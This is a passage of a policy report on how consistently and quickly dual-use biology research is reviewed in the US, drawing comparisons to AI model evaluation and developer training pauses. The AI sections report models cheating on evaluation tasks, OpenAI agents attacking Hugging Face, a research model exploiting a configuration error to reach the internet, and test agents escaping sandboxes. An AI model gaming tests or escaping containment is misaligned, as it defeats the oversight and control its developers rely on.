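The students also rated each project twice, once after reading the summary and once after working through the guided questions. On average, their ratings didn't change. Individual students may have changed their ratings in opposite directions, and the experts rated each project only once, so the questions may still help a real committee. But a committee shouldn't count on a good questionnaire to produce agreement.

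Several features of the study probably exaggerate the disagreement. The reviewers worked alone, and some complained that they didn't have enough information, whereas real committees discuss their cases and can ask the researcher for more detail. The projects were also borderline by design, because the competition bans the most dangerous pathogens and the researchers picked projects that had already raised some concern. Reviewers would presumably agree much more about clearly dangerous work, such as work with smallpox, or clearly safe work, such as work with baker's yeast. On the other hand, the researchers combined the four possible answers on each safeguard into two for the analysis, which may have hidden some disagreement.

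The samples were also small, so the study was likely to detect a difference between experts and students only if their average ratings were about 0.9 points apart. The study didn't find that experts were more consistent, but this is therefore weak evidence that they aren't.

Neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a review of these four projects, because none involved a listed agent. That made them unusual cases for a committee in 2021, but they are more relevant now that the list is gone.

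### Five reviewers from a divided field

Committees usually decide as a group, so the individual disagreements matter only if they carry over into group verdicts. Greene and colleagues made a simple estimate, starting from the two of eight experts who would have stopped the insect project. If a quarter of all experts would stop it, and a university picks five experts at random (the minimum size of an institutional review entity), the chance that none of the five would stop it is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 23.7%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51.3%.

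The same assumptions can be used to calculate how often two such committees would reach different verdicts. If each committee votes without discussion and the majority wins, it stops the insect project when at least three of its five members object, which happens 10.4% of the time. Two committees differ when one stops the project and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 2 × 0.104 × 0.896, or 18.6%. If a single objector is enough to stop the project, each committee stops it 76.3% of the time, and the probability of different verdicts is 2 × 0.763 × 0.237, or 36.2%.

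| Share of experts who would stop the project | Committee has no objector | Two committees differ, majority vote | Two committees differ, one objector is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 23.7% | 18.6% | 36.2% |
| One in eight | 51.3% | 3.2% | 50.0% |

Majority voting looks better in this table, but mainly because the majority usually outvotes the minority. About nine committees in ten would let the insect project continue. If the minority is right about the danger, those committees agree with each other but are wrong. Letting one member block a project gives the minority more influence, but makes the verdict depend heavily on who is on the committee.

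These estimates are based on eight experts, two of whom would stop the insect project. With a sample that small, the real share of experts who would stop it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, so the chance that a committee has no objector could be as high as 85% or below 1%. The arithmetic is useful only for showing how a modest division of opinion affects small groups.

Discussion could reduce the differences, because members can correct one another's mistakes and share what they know. It could also increase them, because people who already agree tend to become more certain after talking to each other, an effect psychologists call *group polarization*. A committee that starts without a dissenter is therefore unlikely to produce one. Greene and colleagues connect this with anecdotal reports from some institutions that their committees approve nearly everything. Committees also aren't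 random samples. A university mostly appoints its own staff, who may share training and habits, so committee members there probably agree with one another more than the calculation assumes, and may differ more from the committee at another university.

The single federal panel in the 2026 policy should make verdicts more consistent, because one group will review every project sent to it. But university committees may still differ over which projects need its review, and they help write the assessments it reads.

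### Two verdicts on the bird flu papers

The federal biosecurity board, NSABB, reviewed the H5N1 papers twice in about four months and reversed itself. In December 2011, its members unanimously advised that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January, 40 flu researchers began a moratorium on such experiments that lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization held a meeting where participants, including the lead researchers, heard unpublished information about the experiments. Rappert recounts that they concluded the journals should publish the papers in full once someone had worked out how to explain them to the public.

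NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the paper by Fouchier's team, after some further scientific clarifications. Both papers came out within three months.

Much had changed between the two reviews. Early accounts of Fouchier's work had led many people to think that ferrets died after catching his virus through the air, but he had since made clear that they didn't. The board now judged that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. The government had also issued its first DURC policy just as the board met, which gave members who feared more such surprises some assurance that agencies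 would catch the next case earlier.

The board's options had also changed. Its original advice assumed that officials could pass the missing details to the scientists and health authorities who needed them, but officials had run into legal and practical obstacles. The realistic choice in March was therefore closer to publishing all the details or keeping them from everyone. A member could vote differently in March without having changed her mind about how dangerous the papers were.

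The board's reversal on Kawaoka's paper is better explained by learning than by inconsistent judgment. Arbitrary judgment would tend to scatter the votes, but every member moved in the same direction after seeing new material. A one-sided agenda could also have produced a unanimous switch, since the members had all heard the same presentations. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to reach the result it did.

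The vote on Fouchier's paper is better evidence of disagreement between reviewers. Eighteen people read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings, and a third of them voted against publication. A panel of five drawn at random from those 18 would have had a majority against publication about 18% of the time. The board's size made its verdict somewhat less dependent on who was selected than the verdict of a minimum-sized university committee would be.

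Outsiders could tell much more easily how far the reversal rested on evidence if each member had written down which new fact changed her mind. An even better check would have been a second group that read the original manuscripts without the new information. If that group had also favored full publication, the board's first verdict would look like the outlier.

### NIH's staff and leaders sort the same projects

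Reviewers inside one agency can also classify the same work differently. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied animal viruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told NIH that it planned to infect mice with hybrid coronaviruses. In an email published by The Intercept (2021), a grants specialist and a program officer at NIH wrote that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause". NIH's committee for such questions nevertheless let the work go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Neither side may have made a mistake, since it is sensible for program staff to flag doubtful cases and for specialists to clear some of them. Still, the two employees had initially leaned against the verdict that Fauci later defended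 in the Senate.

In 2025 the disagreement was reversed, and NIH's leaders took a broader view than the specialists. The May 2025 executive order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It also listed research activities similar to the DURC effects, but included only those that "could result in significant societal consequences", as the Congressional Research Service reported. NIH had to apply this definition to thousands of existing projects without guidance on how severe the consequences had to be.

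NIH gave part of the sorting to grant holders, telling them to look through their own projects for work that might qualify. In June, it announced that it would begin the terminations and suspensions the order called for. NIH (2026), a memo to the agency's own scientists, describes a similar exercise for NIH's laboratories, with biological safety officers and the official in charge of dual-use questions reviewing the projects.

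The dispute was over the list from NIH's infectious disease institute. NIH gave its version in a statement on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. It said the director's office had asked the institute for projects that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Staff there found them but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did meet it, and removed the others. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH said the final decision on each project would follow the White House's new policy.

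Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist group that campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH had suspended by late July. It reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

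Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards were listed because of a single outcome: making an agent resist treatment or evade detection. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended projects used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or escapes the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

The staff and the leaders seem to have been answering different questions, rather than disagreeing about how dangerous tuberculosis research is. The leaders wanted every project that might meet the definition, while the staff went on to decide which projects did. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis could easily belong on only the longer list, so both lists could be correct. If a committee compared them to measure how much reviewers disagree, it would find a large difference, but mostly because the two groups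 had different instructions.

The instructions still mattered a great deal to the scientists. A broad first sort does little harm if each project soon gets a proper review, but NIH confirmed in July 2026 that everything it had identified in 2025 was still paused. By then the provisional verdict had lasted more than a year.

### Narrowing the disagreement

Reviewers may disagree because they know different things, understand the question differently, or tolerate different amounts of risk. The possible remedies address different causes, and there is little evidence for most of them.

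Greene and colleagues recommend that committee members form their own views in private and then share them in full before any discussion starts. Experiments on group decisions in other settings support this. Groups often fix on the first idea they hear or defer to confident and senior members, and private ratings make both less likely. Nobody has shown that private ratings improve DURC reviews, but they take little effort. They would also record how divided the committee was at the start, which a unanimous final report wouldn't show. However, private ratings can't reveal an objection that no member has. In the insect example, nearly a quarter of committees have no objector, and those committees would vote, find that everyone agreed and see no reason to talk further.

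Another proposal is to make reviewers write down how they think the harm would happen, including who or what would suffer and by what route. A risk rating of 4 doesn't show whether a reviewer is worried about a laboratory leak or a terrorist. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk rating of 3.5 and experts gave it 1.8, and the researchers suspect that the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. Written explanations would have shown whether they did, and a sentence in the instructions could have told both groups whether to count it. The same practice might have helped NIH in 2025, since a staff member who had to explain why a tuberculosis study was harmless might have realized that the director's office hadn't asked whether it was. Researchers haven't yet tested whether written explanations make verdicts more consistent. The students'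 ratings didn't change after the guided questions, so written explanations may not help either.

Committees could also compare new projects with a set of reference cases, for which experienced reviewers have agreed on a verdict and explained it. By rating several of these before starting work, a committee would find out whether it was unusually strict or lenient. The study offers only indirect support for this idea. Where reviewers already agree, their judgment could become a default rule. For example, more than 80% of the ratings for the psilocybin project called for better security, so a committee could require this for psychoactive compounds and let researchers argue for an exception. The federal panel could supply reference cases for harder questions, since the U.S. government requires it to report publicly each year on its recommendations. Rather than just count approvals, the panel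 would have to describe a few projects in enough detail for a university committee to recognize a similar one, but without revealing anything dangerous.

Reference cases make reviewers agree more often, whether or not the original verdict was right. The bird flu papers, for example, would have made a bad reference case in January 2012. The panel should therefore revisit its reference cases when new evidence appears.

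Having a second panel review the same cases without seeing the first panel's verdicts is the most direct way to measure how consistent reviewers are. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Choosing papers for a conference is a different task, and competition for limited places probably increases disagreement, but the experiment shows that an institution can measure its own inconsistency with a manageable amount of extra work. The federal panel could split into two groups to review a random sample of proposals separately. If the true rate of disagreement were 18.6%, a sample of 50 would produce about nine split verdicts, enough to reveal a problem and give members specific cases to discuss. A split verdict would also be a good reason to review that proposal again.

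None of this removes disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a risk limit so low that almost anyone would accept it, then requires the precautions needed to stay below it. They concede that this is harder in biology, where the danger may come from people who plan around the precautions. The dispute between Fouchier and his critics suggests how much harder it is, since a fixed limit on expected deaths wouldn't have settled a disagreement between two estimates that differed by a factor of 40 million. Where a limit is impractical, cheaper safeguards may do more good than further argument, because reviewers who disagree about the chance of a theft can still agree to lock the freezer.

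### Consistency in judging AI models

AI evaluations produce numbers, but people can still disagree about the results because someone has to decide what to count. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes.

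The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the same organization tested the same model. METR didn't regard the figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. A developer with a capability threshold at 40 hours could still have used these results to argue either that the model was below the threshold or that it was well above it. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to a scoring rule in writing before running the tests. METR did the next best thing by publishing all three figures, which lets readers see how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

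The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Cheating is a failure in a test of whether a model can do a week of honest engineering, but it is the most important result when the evaluator wants to know whether the model will get around its limits. An average over all the tasks would hide that result. NIH's staff and leaders had a similar problem with their lists in 2025, when they had to answer two questions with one sorting exercise.

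AI developers have also begun to try outside review of a whole risk assessment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called its review "the first of its kind" in a summary carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. A reviewer who sees only the public version may disagree with the company simply for lack of information, which may also be why some reviewers in the iGEM study disagreed with one another.

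However, SecureBio started from a report that Anthropic had already written. A reader who knows the company's conclusion may anchor on it, just as a committee anchors on its first speaker. To learn more about its own consistency, Anthropic could give outside specialists the test results without its conclusions, have them write down whether the model had crossed CB-1 or CB-2, and then compare the answers. It could also let them rerun some of the tests under their own scoring rules. An AI company can give several teams the same model in the same week, while a biology committee reviewing an experiment that hasn't happened yet has nothing to rerun.

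## How long reviews and rule changes take

Having a second panel repeat a review, as NeurIPS did with its papers, makes verdicts easier to trust but takes more time. The virologist may already have to wait for reviewers to decide her case and for officials to write or rewrite the rules. While officials work on the rules, there may be no one who can decide her case. In American biology policy, rewriting the rules has usually caused the longer delay.

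### Six years for two bird flu projects

HHS publishes a few dates for the four projects it reviewed under the P3CO Framework:

| Project | Passed peer review | Referred to HHS | Outcome | End of NIH support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2013 | 2018 | Money released in 2019 | Date not given |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2013 | 2018 | Money released in 2019 | August 2020 |
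| Research at a network of flu centers | Date not given | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not funded | March 2021 |
| Unnamed project | Date not given | 2024 | Not funded | None given |

The first two projects waited about six years after passing peer review for money to run the disputed experiments. More than half of that time was due to the funding pause, which lasted three years and two months, from October 17, 2014, until NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), a news report from that day, describes the extra review that NIH added for such grants.

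HHS gives only the years of referral and release, so its review could have taken anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years. For the other two projects, HHS gives no decision date. After seven years of P3CO reviews, an outsider can't work out how long a typical one took. The new federal panel could easily fix this by including the dates of receipt and recommendation in its annual public report.

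The disputed experiments in the project on transmissibility in mammals were on hold for at least four years and two months, and then had at most 20 months of funding before the grant ended. The researchers kept working during the hold because NIH let them spend the money on other work within the same awards.

Other projects could resume sooner. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that NIH had made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects it had halted, five on flu and five on MERS. Only two of the remaining 11 later went to HHS for review. The other nine may have ended, changed course or fallen outside P3CO's narrower definition.

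The H7N9 project suggests how much timing can matter. The virus first infected people in China in 2013, the year the project passed peer review. The largest wave of human cases came in the winter of 2016–17, during the pause, and cases nearly disappeared after China began vaccinating poultry in 2017. By the time NIH released the money, the threat that had made the research urgent had faded. A supporter of the experiments could call this the clearest harm from the pause, though China brought the virus under control without them, so the missing results may not have mattered much.

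### Quick to stop, slow to replace

Changes to the rules have taken anywhere from 11 months to nearly five years.

| What started the change | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB, the federal biosecurity board, proposes oversight of DURC, June 2007 | First DURC policy, March 2012 | 4 years, 9 months |
| White House pauses funding, October 2014 | White House guidance, January 2017 | 2 years, 3 months |
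| White House guidance, January 2017 | HHS adopts the P3CO Framework, December 2017 | 11 months |
| NSABB recommends broader rules, March 2023 | Combined policy, May 2024 | 1 year, 2 months |
| Combined policy issued, May 2024 | Due to take effect May 6, 2025 | 1 year |
| Executive order to replace that policy, May 5, 2025 | New policy, dated July 20, 2026 | 441 days |

The executive order set a 120-day deadline, which fell on September 2, 2025. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, 321 days late, and became public on July 28.

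Having a draft ready may matter more than having political attention. The board's 2007 proposal led to no policy for more than four years, but the government then issued one less than four months after the board first advised on the bird flu papers. Officials could take the definition of DURC in that 2012 policy from the 2007 report. The 2025 order had the president's signature and a deadline, but the work it required still ran almost a year late. Officials had to design a new federal panel, a ban and rules for foreign research, even though they ended up reusing the 2012 list of effects.

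Stopping research took far less time. NIH stopped accepting new applications two days after the order, under its *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). No other federal agency had issued instructions by May 9, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) announced the suspensions on June 18. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* pointed out that grant holders had less than two weeks, until June 30, to report any affected work that NIH hadn't already found.

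An agency can stop work by issuing a short notice, but before work can restart, officials must agree on what is safe, who decides and what evidence they need. If they haven't settled any of this beforehand, a temporary pause will last as long as the rulemaking does.

Universities also lost the work they had put into the abandoned policy. In January 2025, NIH told them they would have to assess awards already under way when the 2024 policy took effect, but it withdrew those instructions four months later. Institutions now have to prepare for a second set of rules with different definitions, and may reasonably wonder how much to spend on procedures that the next administration could replace.

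### The deadlines of the 2026 policy

The new policy has its own timetable:

| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Funding agencies and other departments | Set up the federal review panel |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Funding agencies | Issue guidance to institutions |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Intelligence, agriculture, state and health chiefs | Publish the list of foreign entities of concern |
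| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Research institutions | Appoint review committees and certifying officials |

These dates are counted from July 20, the date on the policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts from the public release on July 28, which would make each deadline eight days later.

It isn't clear whether agencies met the first two deadlines. CITI Program promised that its September 28 webinar, *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), would explain the policy "prior to the issuance of implementation guidance", so agencies hadn't issued their guidance by late September. A November 17 digest by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the July policy without mentioning any guidance or panel, but this is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, since a short digest could easily leave them out. The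 related standard for screening DNA orders is a worse sign. Ram reported that companies were still waiting for the government's promised guidance eleven days before the standard took effect.

Federally funded potential DGOF research stays suspended until the guidance and the panel are both in place. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged projects as paused. NIH says in its notice that it will lift the suspension once "departments and agencies" have issued guidance and set up the review. If that means every department, one slow agency could delay research unrelated to it. Elsewhere in the notice, NIH ties the pause to its own requirements, which is the more sensible reading.

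If agencies meet every deadline, a researcher whose project NIH suspended in June 2025 could submit her assessment on November 17, 2026, provided her university already had a committee and had finished the paperwork. The panel is supposed to answer within 90 days, by February 15, 2027. Her experiments would by then have been on hold for about 20 months, only three of them for the panel's review.

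The virologist with a new proposal would wait longer. Her university can't send NIH a proposal in this category until its procedures are in place, which could be as late as January 16. The panel reviews only proposals that NIH is considering for funding, so ordinary scientific review comes first. If she applies on January 16, scientific review takes six months, and the panel uses its full 90 days, she gets an answer in mid-October 2027, about two years and five months after NIH stopped taking such applications.

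The 90-day target covers only part of the process. The U.S. government counts from the day the panel receives the review materials, which is after the university has done its work on the assessment. NIH's final decision comes after the panel's review and has no time limit. The panel can also ask for more information, and the policy doesn't specify whether the time spent waiting counts toward the 90 days. If it doesn't, the panel could meet its target by sending back incomplete files.

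### What waiting costs

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) interviewed several people who work in hospital infection control. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California medical center, argued that hospitals can't prevent infections unless scientists keep studying the most threatening pathogens. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology has similar worries. None of the three names a vaccine or an outbreak warning in that article that a pause has delayed. Because nobody can identify a discovery that wasn't made, such examples are hard to find even if pauses do harm.

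The 2014 pause interfered with at least one useful kind of work. Ordinary mice don't fall ill with MERS, so scientists who want to test a vaccine may first adapt the virus to mice. That makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, which the pause was meant to stop, even though the purpose is protective. The White House had allowed exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH used them. A working exemption like this makes a pause much less disruptive to useful research.

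The defenders of delay put more weight on irreversible harm, since officials can approve a wrongly delayed experiment the next year but can't undo a virus's escape from one they wrongly approved. Bhattacharya, NIH's director, justifies the prohibition by the danger to American lives, and the virologist Wain-Hobson calls the policy "long-awaited". Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, told Infection Control Today that the decision emphasizes reducing biosafety and biosecurity risks while continuing to support science.

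Delaying research also carries a risk, which can be roughly estimated. Natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, so the chance that one starts is about 0.8% during any 90-day period and about 10% during a pause of three years and two months. The chance that a delay leads to deaths in a pandemic is lower, because the research would also have to succeed in time and change what health officials do. By this measure, a 90-day review of an experiment that might create a pandemic virus adds little risk. The longer pause adds about 13 times as much, so it needs a correspondingly better reason.

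This calculation doesn't apply to diseases that are already killing people. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those NIH had suspended by late July 2025. If any of them would have led to a better drug, every month of delay does harm, whether or not a new pandemic arrives. The argument from irreversible harm is also weaker for these diseases. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is already widespread, so a laboratory strain with a familiar kind of resistance adds far less danger than a flu virus with a new ability to spread.

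The argument also depends on what officials do with the time. During the 2014 pause, they commissioned a large risk assessment and developed the criteria that HHS later used. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, the projects stayed suspended pending a definition, and no independent panel was reviewing them. A pause reduces the danger while it lasts, but officials face the same decision afterward unless somebody has learned something or improved a safeguard.

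### Ninety days in AI development

A 90-day review is short for a biology grant but long for an AI model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the median model to lead that index has stayed first for about seven weeks. A typical leading model would therefore lose first place before a 90-day review ended, while a 30-day review would usually finish while the model still led.

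A verdict on a model is still useful after the model loses first place, because people keep using the model and it still has its dangerous abilities. The turnover figure mainly measures how closely companies compete. That competition gives each company a reason to resist waiting for a review, since a rival might take the lead in the meantime.

Growth in capability is a better guide to how quickly a verdict goes out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used a stricter version of METR's measure and estimated a doubling time of a little over four months. The table shows how much task length would grow during some of the waits in biology if either rate continued.

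| Wait | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (expedited review) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days (ordinary review) | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 441 days (replacing the 2024 policy) | 31 times | 12 times |

A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous, and METR has trouble measuring the newest models at all, but the difference between the rows is large enough to remain despite considerable error. A 90-day review would be awkward for AI but possible. If a rule took 441 days to replace, the systems it was written for would be able to do only a small fraction of what their successors could.

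Better versions of a biology experiment don't usually arrive every few weeks, so a virologist's proposal is still the same after a 90-day review. In that time, an AI company may have retrained the model under review, connected it to new tools or moved its customers to another model.

### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies have also stopped work over safety, but for much shorter periods. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was shifting resources toward safety. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused *reinforcement learning* (training in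 which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

The next pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that during the pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that they found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

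Anthropic reported in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. It is unclear whether all of that work has restarted.

OpenAI's 11-day pause and NIH's three-year wait aren't directly comparable. OpenAI had a specific fault to repair, controlled the repairs, and could restart without anyone's permission. NIH was waiting for a government-wide decision about which experiments were worth the risk. OpenAI's pause didn't address the similar question of whether the company should build its models, only whether it could contain them.

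Still, OpenAI used the pause well in one respect, because it looked for further weaknesses and found some. Outsiders can't tell whether 11 days was long enough. OpenAI decided that for itself while losing valuable training time, and it didn't announce the restart until October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

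### Fitting the review to the pace

Cutting a 90-day review to 30 days would help, but reviewers who do the same work in a third of the time will make more mistakes. It is better to do some of the work before the model or proposal arrives.

One way to shorten reviews is to review a class of capability instead of each model. Reviewers could decide in advance what safeguards any model needs if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. When a new model appears, they only have to establish whether it has that capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds already work roughly like this. In biology, RAND's proposed criteria could similarly let reviewers sort the easy cases quickly and spend their time on the rest.

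But a verdict on a class can become outdated. Safeguards reviewers chose in January may be too weak by December, or needlessly strict if defenders have caught up. The U.S. government plans to review its biology policy at least every four years, which is enough time for 12 doublings at the slower of the two AI rates. An AI rule of this kind would need an expiry date measured in months, so that somebody has to review it again.

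Reviewers can also begin during training. Developers save copies of a model as it learns, and evaluators could test one every few weeks. By the end of training, they would know most of what they needed and could then check the final version. If that check took two weeks, task length would grow by about 8% at the four-month doubling rate, compared with 67% over 90 days. The final check still matters because late training or better tools can add abilities missing from earlier copies.

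Another reason to start reviews early is that the Hugging Face attack and the September incident both involved models that OpenAI was still testing or training. A review that began when the company was ready to release a model would have come too late for either. The biology rules handle this better because they require researchers to keep evaluating their work and to stop if the risk rises. Biologists could go further by asking for approval in stages. The virologist might first run her experiment with a harmless relative of the virus, and the panel could use the results to decide on the next step instead of forecasting everything at the start.

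Provisional limits are the third option, though experience in biology mostly suggests caution about them. A developer could release a model to a small group of customers, monitor them closely, and widen access once the reviewers had finished. This works when the model runs on the developer's own computers and the developer can withdraw access, but not when anyone can download the model's files, since nobody can recall the copies.

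The limits also need a rule for what happens when reviewers miss them. Under American drug law, a company that wants to test a new drug in people may generally begin 30 days after applying unless regulators object, so slow regulators can't block a trial by doing nothing. The 2026 biology policy has no such rule, so a project stays unfunded if the panel misses its target. The default is the reverse for most AI models, because no American law makes their developers wait for a verdict before release.

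The default should depend on whether a mistake could be irreversible. An experiment that might create a pandemic virus, or the release of a very capable model's files, should not go ahead if the reviewers miss the deadline. For a study of ordinary drug resistance, or a hosted model that the company can still restrict, it would be reasonable to let the work go ahead after the deadline under the provisional safeguards. Officials would have to classify cases before the review period starts, when they don't yet know whose project or product will be under review.

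## What a review can order, enforce and make public

Under the P3CO Framework, the HHS panel could reach several verdicts, but each was only advice to the agency funding the research. Researchers who didn't need that funding could ignore the panel.

### The verdicts and their use

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) gave the panel four main options for judging a project: acceptable as proposed, acceptable if the researchers modified certain experiments, acceptable with extra safeguards, or unacceptable. The safeguards included better containment, tests of whether drugs and vaccines worked against the altered pathogen, and a plan for communicating the results responsibly. If a project failed any of the eight criteria, the panel had to recommend against funding it.

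| Outcome | Use in the four P3CO cases |
|---|---|
| Fund as proposed | Never |
| Fund with changes or safeguards | The two bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had halted |
| Fund only the part without enhanced pathogens | The network of flu centers, referred in 2019 |
| Refuse the whole project | The unnamed project referred in 2024 |

HHS hasn't published the changes it asked for in the two bird flu projects. For its 2023 report, GAO compared the award terms with the panel's recommendations and found that they matched. The only example it gives is an extra reporting requirement, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel changed the experiments or mainly asked for more paperwork.

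HHS has described the 2019 verdict in two ways. On an older web page, HHS said the panel accepted some of the enhanced-pathogen work with extra safeguards, but NIH's infectious disease institute dropped it anyway. On its current page, HHS says the panel found this work "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". These accounts could both be accurate, because work that needs more safeguards isn't acceptable as proposed. But the older one makes the institute look stricter than the panel, while the current one suggests that the panel refused the work. With only four cases on record, this difference affects how strict the panel appears.

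The panel couldn't overrule the institute. HHS officials told GAO that, according to the National Security Council, only the funding agency has the authority to award money and attach conditions. In these four cases, the institute never funded work that the panel had advised against. The 2026 policy keeps this arrangement for research outside the banned category.

Under P3CO, strong enough safeguards could make a dangerous experiment acceptable. Safeguards alone are no longer enough under the new policy, so the two bird flu projects probably couldn't get federal money today.

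### Why reviewers change experiments more often than they stop them

A proposal usually contains many experiments, and reviewers may object to only one or two. The agency can still fund the rest without those, since its peer reviewers have already rated that work highly. NIH could do this with the flu centers because much of their work didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The 2024 project consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work, so removing that work would have left little to fund. The different outcomes may reflect how the researchers assembled their proposals more than how dangerous the experiments were.

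Researchers can also make changes before the panel sees a proposal. GAO explained in 2026 that when the institute's own committee decided a project needed the panel's review, the researcher could go ahead with it, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Removing the work avoids a long wait. The four cases don't include researchers who removed work, so the review has probably changed more research than HHS's list suggests.

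Biosafety committees inside HHS agencies work similarly, withholding approval until the researcher has addressed every concern. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that the agency hadn't denied funding or approval to any pathogen project because of its risks. The projects may have been safe, the committees may have fixed problems early, or they may have been reluctant to refuse a colleague.

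Reviewers who can always request one more safeguard may never decide whether anyone should do the experiment at all. The changes they request can also remove the reason for doing it. If the virologist switches to a harmless relative of her virus, the work becomes much safer, but it may not show which changes to the dangerous virus matter. Reviewers should then reassess the benefits, because the original estimate was for a different experiment.

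### What federal money reaches

NIH can enforce a verdict by writing the panel's changes into the terms of a grant and no longer paying a researcher who ignores them. This works well for university scientists, most of whom need federal grants, but NIH can't use it against a laboratory that never applies for one.

White House science officials told GAO that they had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded research because they understood that federal money supported most work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Neither they nor the National Security Council could tell GAO how much of that work was privately funded. Gryphon estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens is private, but the share could be much higher or lower for the riskiest experiments.

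In April 2021 a laboratory told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it planned to make a hybrid of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the laboratory was privately funded and that, as GAO acknowledged, the government wouldn't have known about the project if the laboratory hadn't reported it. CDC thought that an escape could cause a public health emergency. In November it added such hybrids to the select agent list, which has the force of law regardless of who funds the research.

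The government could therefore regulate a private experiment within seven months, once it knew about the work. But the new rule covered only hybrids of those two viruses. Boston University's hybrid combined two variants of the COVID-19 virus, so it fell outside both the select agent rules and the P3CO review.

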